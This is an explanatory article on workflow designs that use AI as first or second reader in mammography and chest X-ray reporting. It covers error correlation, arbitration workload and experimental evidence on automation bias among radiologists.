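# AI as First Reader or Second Reader in Medical Imaging: Workflow Designs and Their Safety Trade-offs

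## How medical images are read and where AI can be placed

In radiology, interpreting a medical image is called reading. The reader is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, though specially trained radiographers also read in British breast screening. Machine-learning software can now do part of this job, taking the image files and returning a score, marks around suspicious areas, or the text of a report. A hospital or screening programme that buys such software must decide where to use its output in the reading process. The radiologist can see the output from the start or only after committing to an opinion, or the AI can count as one of two readers, with another person settling disagreements. Even with identical software, this choice determines which mistakes someone can still catch and how much specialist time the process uses.

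### From the scanner to the decision

The NHS invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. A radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above and one from the side, and the four images go to a digital archive. The first reader compares them with any earlier mammograms the service holds and records whether the woman needs further tests. A second reader then reads the same images. *Breast screening* (2024), the official guidance for readers in England, requires this second reading.

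If both readers find nothing, the woman gets a letter and another invitation three years later. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates, deciding whether to recall her to an assessment clinic for further tests. Services differ in which cases they send to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres. One arbitrated only disagreements, while the other also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall. With two human readers, the first centre sent 3.9% of women to arbitration and the second sent 11.3%. A cancer that both readers passed as normal does not usually reach an arbitrator, so arbitration can cancel unnecessary recalls but does little to find cancers that both readers missed.

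A chest X-ray goes through fewer steps. Suppose a man arrives at hospital with a cough. The radiographer's images go onto a worklist, and one radiologist reads them alongside the referral note and any older scans, then writes and signs the report. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes the radiologist who approves the report as taking full responsibility for it. There is no recall step or arbitration. The doctor treating the man acts on the report, and if the radiologist overlooked a small nodule, nobody is assigned to check the images again.

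AI can be used at several points in the chest route. Software can move urgent cases up the worklist. In one hospital deployment reviewed in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), reordering cut the mean time to a report on scans showing a clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Software can also mark the image, fill in a draft of the report, or compare the radiologist's finished report with its own findings and raise an alert only where the two differ.

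### One reader or two

In single reading, one human interprets each examination, and in double reading, two do. Double reading of mammograms is standard in Europe, while single reading is the norm in America, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues note in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023). Even in Britain, second readers are used mainly in screening. According to RAD Magazine's *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, national guidance does not require a second reader for women who come to a clinic with symptoms, and practice varies between departments.

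The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favor double reading. The Commission's evidence summary estimates that among 1,000 women, 7 of whom have breast cancer, two readers would find 6 of the cancers and one reader would find 5. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screens. Adding a second radiologist who did not know the first one's opinion raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but it also added 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for each extra cancer.

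In the guidelines as of July 2026, the panel suggested against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI, but suggested giving AI support to two human readers. It rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

### The measures

Screening studies report the same few measures, and nearly all of them are calculated from a table with four cells. The table below uses rounded English figures. The recalls and detected cancers follow the rates in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) for 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's opinion. The three missed cancers follow the rate in the London sample of Warren and colleagues.

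| Of 1,000 women screened | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for further tests | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the process flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 957 of 988, or about 97%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 9 of 40, or 22.5%. The *recall rate* is 4% and the *cancer detection rate* is 9 per 1,000. The three women in the lower left cell have *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

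Specificity is high in every study, but so many of the women screened are healthy that one percentage point of it is about ten women per 1,000, more than all the cancers the screen finds. Sensitivity depends heavily on how long the researchers follow the women and what they count as a missed cancer. Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening round three years later, roughly 5 more per 1,000, which gave ordinary double reading a sensitivity of 48.0%. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 British trial in which double reading had a sensitivity of 87.7%, but follow-up was incomplete. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in counting, and sensitivities from different studies can be compared only when their follow-up is comparable.

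AI software gives each examination a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an examination counts as suspicious. This threshold is called the *operating point*. A lower threshold catches more of the 12 cancers but also flags more of the 988 healthy women, so a claim that an AI is "more sensitive than radiologists" means little without the specificity at the same threshold. In the London study, Google, which made the system, used 10,000 other cases from each centre to set the threshold there. The right threshold also depends on how the AI's result is used. A threshold that works well when a human panel reviews every AI recall could be a bad one for software that recalls women on its own.

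### Three questions behind "first" and "second"

People use "first" and "second" reader to describe three different things: who looks first, who sees whose opinion before deciding, and whose opinion can end the process. Even when every reader is human, one of these does not determine the others.

In England, the second reader always reads the images after the first. The screening software can be set to hide the first reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place, but Cooper and colleagues found that it was hidden for only 34.2% of 1.1 million women. Seeing the first opinion seems to influence the second reader. For women at their first screen whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time when the opinion was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Centres chose their own settings, so other differences between centres may explain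 part of this gap. When the first reader had judged the images normal, visibility made no difference. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, second readers start without the first opinion but can look it up, along with the name of the colleague who gave it. They agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves.

In these programmes, neither human reader can issue a normal result alone, because it requires two matching opinions or an arbitrator's decision. In American single reading, one opinion is enough.

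The literature on AI uses the same terms in still other ways. In *Breast screening*, the "first reader" is the human who reads first, and each reader must do at least 1,500 such reads a year. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) describes a first-reader AI as one that analyses the images before anyone else, after which the radiologist works from the candidates it has marked. Gleeson and colleagues use the term in much the same way, and wrote in 2023 that no such system was yet licensed for clinical work.

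*AI-first reading* is used broadly here to mean any design in which the AI's output exists before the human forms an opinion and shapes what the human sees, or whether a human looks at all. A *second reader* is a human or an AI whose opinion comes after, or independently of, a first reader's. This definition covers two arrangements that require quite different amounts of human reading time. In single reading, the radiologist finishes, the AI's marks appear, and the same radiologist looks again, which takes extra time. In European screening, the AI can replace the second human reader, which saves a human read on every examination the software can handle.

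| Design | Who looks first | Who sees whose opinion | What ends the process | AI-first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report | AI | The radiologist sees the AI's text before settling on a view | The radiologist's signature | Yes |
| Concurrent reading | AI | The human sees the AI's marks or scores during the first look | The human's decision | Yes |
| Triage | AI | Readers may or may not see the score | A human decision, but the score sets how soon a human looks or how many must | Yes |
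| Second reader | Either | The human commits before seeing the AI's output | Agreement; otherwise an arbitrator or, in single reading, the same human after another look | No |
| Additional AI read after two humans | Humans | The two humans decide without the AI's output | The humans' decision, unless they pass a case that the AI flags; then an arbitrator | No |
| Arbitration | Two earlier readers, one of whom may be an AI | The arbitrator usually sees both opinions | The arbitrator's decision | Depends on the earlier reads |
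| AI with no human | AI | No human gives an opinion | The AI's score and its threshold | Yes |

The column showing what each reader sees is important for two reasons. People tend to check a machine's output less than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A second opinion is also most useful when its errors differ from those of the first.

The triage row covers designs that give the AI very different amounts of influence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so it had a substantial influence on the final result. Reordering a worklist gives the software much less influence, since a radiologist still reads every case. But a radiologist who knows that software sorted the list has a hint about the top case before opening it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* raises this as a problem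 for trainees, who lose the chance to read an urgent scan without that hint.

Other designs use arbitration, but the arbitrator's view is not independent. In the London study, the AI's boxes appeared on the images and the human reader's decision was in the paperwork, so the arbitrating pairs could tell which opinion came from the AI.

Each row describes a position AI can take, and one product can fill several. Dembrower and colleagues tested one commercial system in a study of 55,581 Swedish women, using it as a partner to one radiologist, as a third reader beside two, and as the only reader, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

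### An AI that finishes first but stays hidden

An AI may finish analyzing a scan within seconds, hours before a radiologist reads it. If the workstation withholds the result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, the AI is still a second reader in terms of independence, because the radiologist has the same information as if the software had run the next morning.

The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, draws the same distinction. In its example of second reading, the output appears only after the clinician has completed a conventional interpretation. In concurrent reading, the output is available at any time during the interpretation. The distinction does not depend on when the software runs.

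The AI's result has to stay hidden until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. Using the AI's score to order the worklist or to decide which radiologist gets the case reveals some of that information early. In England, second readers with the blind setting on could still look up the first reader's opinion in a woman's paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues thought this was rare because readers have so little time. The system should also keep the radiologist's original opinion after the AI's result appears, because any later revision, though it may well be an improvement, is no longer independent of the AI.

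A radiologist who knows a check is coming may read less carefully, whatever the screen shows. This applies equally to the first of two human readers, and it does not pull the radiologist towards the AI's answer on a particular image.

If the software starts only when the radiologist opens the image, and its marks appear ten seconds later while the radiologist is still looking, the design is AI-first reading even though the radiologist started before the AI.

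## What a second reader adds when errors are independent

A second reader helps only when the first reader is wrong and the second is right. How often this happens depends on how accurate each reader is and on whether the two tend to make errors on the same images. Basic probability is enough to separate these two factors and to quantify what is lost when the human sees the AI's answer first.

In a hypothetical screening round of 10,000 women, 80 have breast cancer. The human reader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, and would miss 20 cancers alone. The AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%, and alone would miss 16 cancers but raise more false alarms than the human.

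### Cancers that both readers miss

Write s₁ for the human's sensitivity and s₂ for the AI's. The probability that both miss a given cancer is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + ρ√(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂))

The first term multiplies the two miss rates, which here gives 25% × 20% = 5%, or 4 of the 80 cancers. This term alone gives the share of cancers that both readers miss if their errors are independent. Independence means that the AI is as likely to miss a cancer the human found as one the human missed.

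The second term adjusts for correlation between the two readers' misses. If each cancer is scored 1 when a reader misses it and 0 when the reader finds it, ρ (rho) is the ordinary correlation between the human's scores and the AI's. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying it by ρ gives the amount to add to the probability that both readers miss a cancer. In the example, the square root equals 0.173. With ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 8.7 percentage points, so both readers miss 13.7% of the cancers, or about 11.

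| Of 80 cancers | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both find it | 48 | 55 |
| Only the human finds it | 12 | 5 |
| Only the AI finds it | 16 | 9 |
| Neither finds it | 4 | 11 |

The AI has the same sensitivity in both columns, but it can catch 16 of the human's misses in one and only 9 in the other. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a vendor's sensitivity figure how many more cancers its own readers would find with the software. In the worst case, the human also misses all 16 of the cancers that the AI misses, and the AI catches only 4 that the human missed. This happens when ρ is about 0.87, the highest value possible for two readers with these sensitivities.

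Errors can correlate without either reader influencing the other. Suppose 40 of the 80 cancers are obvious and both readers find them all. Of the 40 difficult ones, the human finds 50% and the AI finds 60%. The overall sensitivities are still 75% and 80%, and errors within the difficult group are independent, but both readers miss 8 cancers instead of 4, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29. Any real set of mammograms mixes obvious cancers with difficult ones, so a ρ of zero is unlikely even for readers who never see each other's opinions.

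### Three ways to combine two opinions

Among the 9,920 healthy women, the human wrongly flags 397 and the AI wrongly flags 595. If these errors are independent, both flag only 24 of the same women, and they disagree about 944. They also disagree about 28 of the women with cancer, so a programme needs a rule for deciding 972 cases in total.

| Rule | Cancers found (of 80) | Healthy women recalled (of 9,920) |
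|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60 | 397 |
| AI alone | 64 | 595 |
| Recall if either reader says so | 76 | 968 |
| Recall only if both say so | 48 | 24 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 70 | 260 |

Recalling every woman flagged by either reader finds all the cancers the second reader can add, but it sends almost one healthy woman in ten for further tests. Requiring both readers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but finds 12 fewer cancers than the human would have found alone. The results of arbitration depend on the arbitrator. The last row assumes an arbitrator who recalls 80% of the disputed women with cancer and 25% of the disputed healthy women, which is hard to do when only one disputed case in 35 is a cancer.

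Arbitration is also slow. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five British services and assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. At that rate, 972 arbitrations take as long as about 4,900 reads, nearly half of the 10,000 that the AI saves by replacing a second human. Two human readers also need arbitration, so the net saving is larger than the remaining 5,100 or so reads, but it is still well below 10,000.

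Correlated false alarms reduce the arbitration workload, but they also mean that more false alarms lead to recall without further review. With ρ = 0.5 among the healthy women, the two readers disagree about only 483 of them but agree on 255 false alarms. A service that arbitrates only disagreements will recall all 255.

In practice, a human and an AI seem to share far fewer false alarms than two humans do. In Warren and colleagues' results from the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, two human readers both flagged about 750 women, while the human and the AI both flagged only about 360. These counts come from subtracting the arbitrated cases from all cases flagged by at least one reader. Fewer than 200 women in each group had cancer, so most of the difference must be healthy women. With the AI as second reader, 9.4% of women at this centre went to arbitration, close to the 9.7%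 in the invented example with independent errors.

In the same study, arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's extra sensitivity. If a recall by either reader had been enough, a human and the AI would have reached a sensitivity of 65.4% and a specificity of 88.2%, compared with 55.7% and 91.3% for two humans. After arbitration, the sensitivities were 49.2% and 48.0%, respectively. The arbitrators raised specificity to almost 97%, but they also overruled 93 correct AI recalls.

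English arbitrators are also strict when both readers are human. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women whose mammograms two people read independently. At repeat screens the first reader recalled 3.90% of women and the second 3.61%, but the final recall rate was 3.01%, lower than either. Arbitration in England is evidently much closer to requiring both readers to agree than to recalling every woman whom either reader would recall.

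### The cost of seeing the AI's answer first

So far the human has formed an opinion without the AI's. Now suppose the AI's result is on the screen from the start. The cancers at risk are the 12 that the human would have caught and the AI calls normal, or 15% of the total. Let a be the probability that the human adopts the AI's "normal" for one of these. The share of cancers missed then rises from 5% to

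5% + 15% · a

In general, this is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + a · s₁(1 − s₂). With a = 0.3, another invented number, the process misses 9.5% of the cancers, or 7.6 instead of 4. With a = 1, the human catches none of the 16 cancers the AI misses, so the process misses all 16.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that errors are independent apart from the deference, that the human reads as carefully as before, and that the human recalls every woman with cancer whom the AI correctly flags. It also assumes that a is the same for every cancer, which is probably wrong. The relevant rate is how often readers defer on cancers that the AI misses, and many of those cancers will be faint. A reader who is already unsure is presumably more likely to drop a recall when the AI does not flag the image, so a rate measured over ordinary images could be too low.

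Deference also loses the most cancers when the two readers differ most. With ρ = 0.5, the human finds only about 5 cancers that the AI misses, and a deference rate of 0.3 loses 1.5 of them.

Deferring to the AI also reduces false recalls. The human would have wrongly recalled 373 healthy women whom the AI classifies as normal, and deferring to it 30% of the time spares 112 of them. Whether this benefit outweighs 3.6 missed cancers is a value judgment.

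More importantly, a correct AI prompt can rescue a cancer that the human would have missed. The 5% + 15% · a formula takes this for granted, since it assumes the human accepts all such prompts. If the human accepts them with probability b, the missed share becomes

5% + 15% · a + 20% · (1 − b)

A human working without AI misses 25% of cancers, or 20. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, a human who sees the AI's answer first misses 19.5%, or 15.6. So AI-first reading can beat a single unaided reader, and in this example it does as long as the human acts on at least 23% of the correct prompts.

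There is also evidence that good prompts help readers find more cancers. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, readers with AI support found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 5.8 in a control group without it, while the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. The confidence interval for the extra cancers was 0.9 to 5.4 per 1,000, and differences between the groups of women could explain some of the increase.

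But a reader can benefit from the AI's prompts without seeing them first. If the human commits to an opinion before looking at the AI's marks, the term 15% · a drops out. With b still at 0.5, the process misses 12 cancers instead of 15.6. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, which used the AI in roughly this way, as an additional read. Senior readers looked again at 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. That is about 122 second looks per additional cancer, though most were quick.

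The best counterargument is that b may depend on the order. A reader who has already recorded "normal" might be reluctant to reverse it, even if they would have followed the AI's mark had it been there from the start. In the example, showing the AI's answer second loses its advantage if this reluctance cuts b from 0.5 to below about 0.28. The formula alone therefore can't determine which order is better, but it shows which two rates a reader study would have to measure.

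### How far the errors overlap in practice

Two blinded human readers clearly do not make independent errors. In the Dutch screens reported in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616. If the second reader was as sensitive as the first and their errors were independent, the pair would have missed only about 13 cancers, or 0.13 per 1,000 screens. The London sample had about 3 interval cancers per 1,000. Some of those grew after the screen, and the London women were followed for longer than the Dutch, but neither seems likely to explain a twentyfold difference.

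The results of Kelly and colleagues allow a rough estimate of ρ for a human and an AI. Over 39 months, 17.3 cancers per 1,000 women were found. The first human reader had flagged 7.5 of them and the AI 9.3. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have flagged 12.8. The actual figure was 10.2, which gives a ρ of about 0.6. The same calculation for two human readers gives about 0.75, assuming the second was about as sensitive as the first.

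On these numbers, the AI's errors overlap heavily with a human's, but less than another human's would. Consistent with this, the human and AI pair flagged 231 cancers that the two humans missed, while the two humans flagged 40 that the human and AI pair missed. However, in four of the five services the readers could see each other's opinions, which would increase the overlap between the two humans' errors.

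Both values of ρ are rough. Many cancers that surfaced up to three years later were probably invisible on the original images, and counting each one as a shared miss inflates ρ. Leaving them out biases it the other way, because the remaining cancers are by definition ones that human readers found. The AI's detections are also overcounted, because they include women with cancer whom it flagged for the wrong spot. It marked the correct spot in only a little more than half of the later cancers it flagged.

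A second estimate comes from an experiment in which the second reader could see the first reader's marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with either an AI or another radiologist as first reader. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of the 52 readings where the first had missed it, and dismissed it in 13 of the 316 where the first had found it. The correlation between the two readers' misses is again about 0.6. Part of this must come from difficult images and part from seeing the first opinion, but these totals don't show how much comes from each.

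Fatigue could also make both readers miss the same cancers. In England, the two readers usually go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades towards the end, it fades on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, a randomised trial of 1.19 million women at 46 centres. For half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first. This made no difference to how often the readers found cancer (0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order) or how often they disagreed (3.43% and 3.48%). Reversing the order also had no effect in the 16 centres that hid the first reader's opinion from the second.

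The explanation appears to be that there were no coinciding lapses to separate. Individual readers recalled fewer women as a batch went on, from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth, but their cancer detection did not fall. On this evidence, fatigue within a batch causes few of the misses that a second reader needs to catch, so the fact that software does not get tired is a weak reason to pair it with a human.

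*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that mammographic lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The studies that break misses down by type suggest that the overlap is incomplete, and that the missed cancers differ most consistently in size. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that the 15 cancers an AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that human readers missed had a median size of 21 mm. In the cohort of Sossavi and colleagues, which used a different AI product, the averages were 10.4 mm and 16.2 mm respectively. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had its clearest advantage over humans for tumours of 20 to 30 mm.

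The larger tumours that people overlook can be hard to see despite their size, because some cancers spread through the breast without forming a distinct lump.

| Missed cancers in Sossavi and colleagues | Missed by at least one human first reader (15) | Missed by the AI (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 7 | 7 |
| Asymmetry or denser area | 4 | 0 |
| Distortion of the tissue | 2 | 1 |
| Microcalcifications, with or without a mass | 2 | 0 |

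The AI's misses were nearly all masses, while the humans' were more varied. Six of the 15 cancers that humans missed were invasive lobular carcinomas, a type that made up only 15 of the 95 cancers in the study. These numbers are tiny, and the list of AI misses may be incomplete, since the AI's stated sensitivity of 83.6% would mean about 16 misses. Van Winkel and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction for calcifications, but it was not statistically significant. Raters reported calcifications as the visible lesion in 27% of assessments of human-missed cancers and 18% of assessments of AI-missed ones. The study included only cancers on which human and AI opinions differed, so it cannot show how many cancers both miss.

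In chest X-ray reporting, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) looked at cases in which the original report, the AI's report or both contained an error. Only one of the two reports was wrong in 73% of these cases in one dataset and 79% in another. These percentages show little about how well the two complement each other unless their error rates are also known. If each made errors in 20% of all cases, for example, fully independent errors would put the figure at 89%, so 73% could well reflect a good deal of overlap. A hospital would need both readers' results on the same cases to calculate ρ. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require these results.

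## How seeing the AI's answer first changes the human read

The previous section used an invented number for how often a reader drops a correct recall because the AI calls the image normal. Several experiments offer evidence about the real figure. Most give radiologists images on which the AI is often wrong, then compare their decisions with the ones they make without the AI or before seeing its answer. Readers do follow wrong answers, sometimes strikingly often. They also reject some right ones, which gets much less attention.

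### Three explanations and what they predict

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* distinguishes two errors that automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, can cause. The reader may pass a mammogram with a cancer as normal (an error of omission) or call a normal mammogram suspicious (an error of commission). A reader with a strong automation bias can be expected to make both, copying the AI's misses as well as its false alarms.

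Anchoring occurs when the first opinion people encounter pulls their own later judgement towards it, with or without AI. In *Biasing influence of mental shortcuts* (2022), information that radiologists received beforehand sometimes overrode what the mammograms showed, although the same radiologists read the same images very accurately without it. Anchoring also predicts errors in both directions, but as a matter of degree. A suspicion score of 35 out of 100 should pull a reader's estimate towards 35, whether the estimate would otherwise have been higher or lower. The anchor can also be the reader's own earlier opinion, which would explain the reluctance to reverse a recorded "normal" discussed in the previous section.

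Marks on an image may reduce search, with the reader examining the marked places and then stopping. This would lead to more missed cancers in the unmarked parts of the breast. It would not explain why a reader accepts a false alarm, because the reader looks directly at the marked spot and can judge it. Reduced search might even lower the number of false recalls, since a reader who searches less finds fewer suspicious shadows that the AI did not mark.

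| | The AI misses a cancer | The AI raises a false alarm | The reader sees the AI's answer only after deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More misses | More false recalls | The reader may still give way |
| Anchoring | More misses | More false recalls | The reader's own opinion becomes the anchor |
| Reduced search | More misses | Little change, or fewer false recalls | The first look is unaffected |

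All three explanations predict that readers will miss more of the cancers that the AI misses, so counting missed cancers does not help distinguish between them. False alarms and eye movements are more informative.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured all of these in one experiment. *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI made by Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It correctly flagged 26 cancers and marked nothing on 6 normal mammograms.

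On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the unaided readers as 32% more sensitive, but the gap is 32 percentage points. With the AI, the readers lost about 45% of the cancers they had caught on their own. Taken at face value, this is a deference rate of 0.45, compared with 0.3 in the invented example.

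Readers made fewer false recalls, however, when they saw the AI's wrong marks. On the mammograms of the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% without the marks to 39% with them. Simple automation bias would predict more false recalls. Both figures are very low, so these mammograms looked suspicious to people as well.

The eye-tracking data are partly consistent with reduced search. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 places per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. According to Hall, the researchers interpreted the lower rate as reduced search effort and the shorter fixations as a quicker, more superficial look at the false prompts. They saw no such changes when the AI was right.

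These changes are statistically significant but small, at around 6% and 4%. Looking at 6% fewer places per second seems unlikely, on its own, to make readers miss nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Many readers probably looked at the cancer, noticed that the AI had not marked it, and dismissed it.

The order of the sessions is also a problem, because every reader did the unaided round first. If the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, their sensitivity on the AI's misses would have fallen and their specificity on its false alarms would have risen, which is the pattern the study found. The AI may have caused this reluctance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged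 a region on it without the AI, and only two did so with the marks visible. The readers may have found a score of 35 reassuring. Giving half of them the AI in the first round would have helped separate the AI's effect from the effect of a second session.

Other eye-tracking studies confirm that AI changes where radiologists look, but the change is not always harmful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, compared screening reads with and without AI. With AI, readers spent more time on the lesions and covered less of the breast, yet their diagnostic accuracy improved. In a small chest X-ray pilot, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists read more slowly when boxes were visible from the start. They reached the lesion sooner but also covered more of the lungs than without boxes.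 So marks do not always narrow the search, and a narrower search can still find more cancers if the marks are good enough.

### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen showed a category presented as the output of a new AI product, but the researchers had written these suggestions themselves. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave readers a reason to trust the product, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

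| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who had been reading for more than 15 years on average, chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because its baseline is reading with correct ones. Those presumably helped the readers, so some of the drop is the loss of that help. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since a reader can be off by one category without changing the woman's care.

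Experience seems to make a large difference in how much the AI's false alarms sway readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Inexperienced readers did 30 readings of scans on which the AI raised a false alarm. They rated 19 as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when they saw the false alarm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

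Experience could therefore explain why the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues resisted false alarms so well, but it did not protect them when the AI missed a cancer. It makes sense that experience would help less there, because an experienced reader can inspect and reject a mark but has no particular place to check when a cancer is unmarked.

Trainees seem to be swayed by AI estimates whether the estimates are right or wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents received cancer risk estimates that were deliberately right or wrong. They chose the correct management in 84.0% of assessments with a right estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. The drop was mostly among residents early in their training.

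According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had five radiologists each read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI systems. The sessions were at least two weeks apart. With AI, three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the systems consistently made them more accurate. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some systems because false positives increased.

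These radiologists had one to six years' experience, so their acceptance of false alarms fits the aneurysm results. Their increased confidence is a bit worrying because, in some pairings, they asked for senior review less often even though their own accuracy had not improved. A department that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the software a success.

### Testing the order directly

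In all of these experiments, readers who had the AI's answer could see it from the start, so none of them shows whether the order matters. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied the order in *Who Goes First?*. They recruited veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, 19 of whom completed the task. Each radiologist decided which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's confidence scores and flags along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. The researchers judged answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier.

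| | AI shown at the start | AI shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Present findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

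Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first agreed with it slightly more, as anchoring predicts. The extra agreement came mostly from findings that need no urgent care. For critical findings, the two groups reported nearly the same share of what the AI had flagged (67% and 65%). The group that saw the AI first agreed with it more whether or not it was right. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, this group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%), and these effects nearly cancelled out.

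Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than either group. The rates of missed findings and false positives are more informative, but they also differ by only about one percentage point between the groups. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy or time.

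The provisional group used the AI surprisingly little. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with its flags. By a rough calculation from the published rates, they adopted about one in ten of the flags they had at first passed over. In the previous section's example, the later position kept its advantage only if readers acted on at least 28% of correct prompts. About half of the AI's flags were wrong, so it was reasonable to ignore many of them, but one in ten still seems low given that the AI was more accurate than the readers.

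A newer mammography experiment had almost the opposite result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues in Milan showed six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, having secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Readers followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after their own read.

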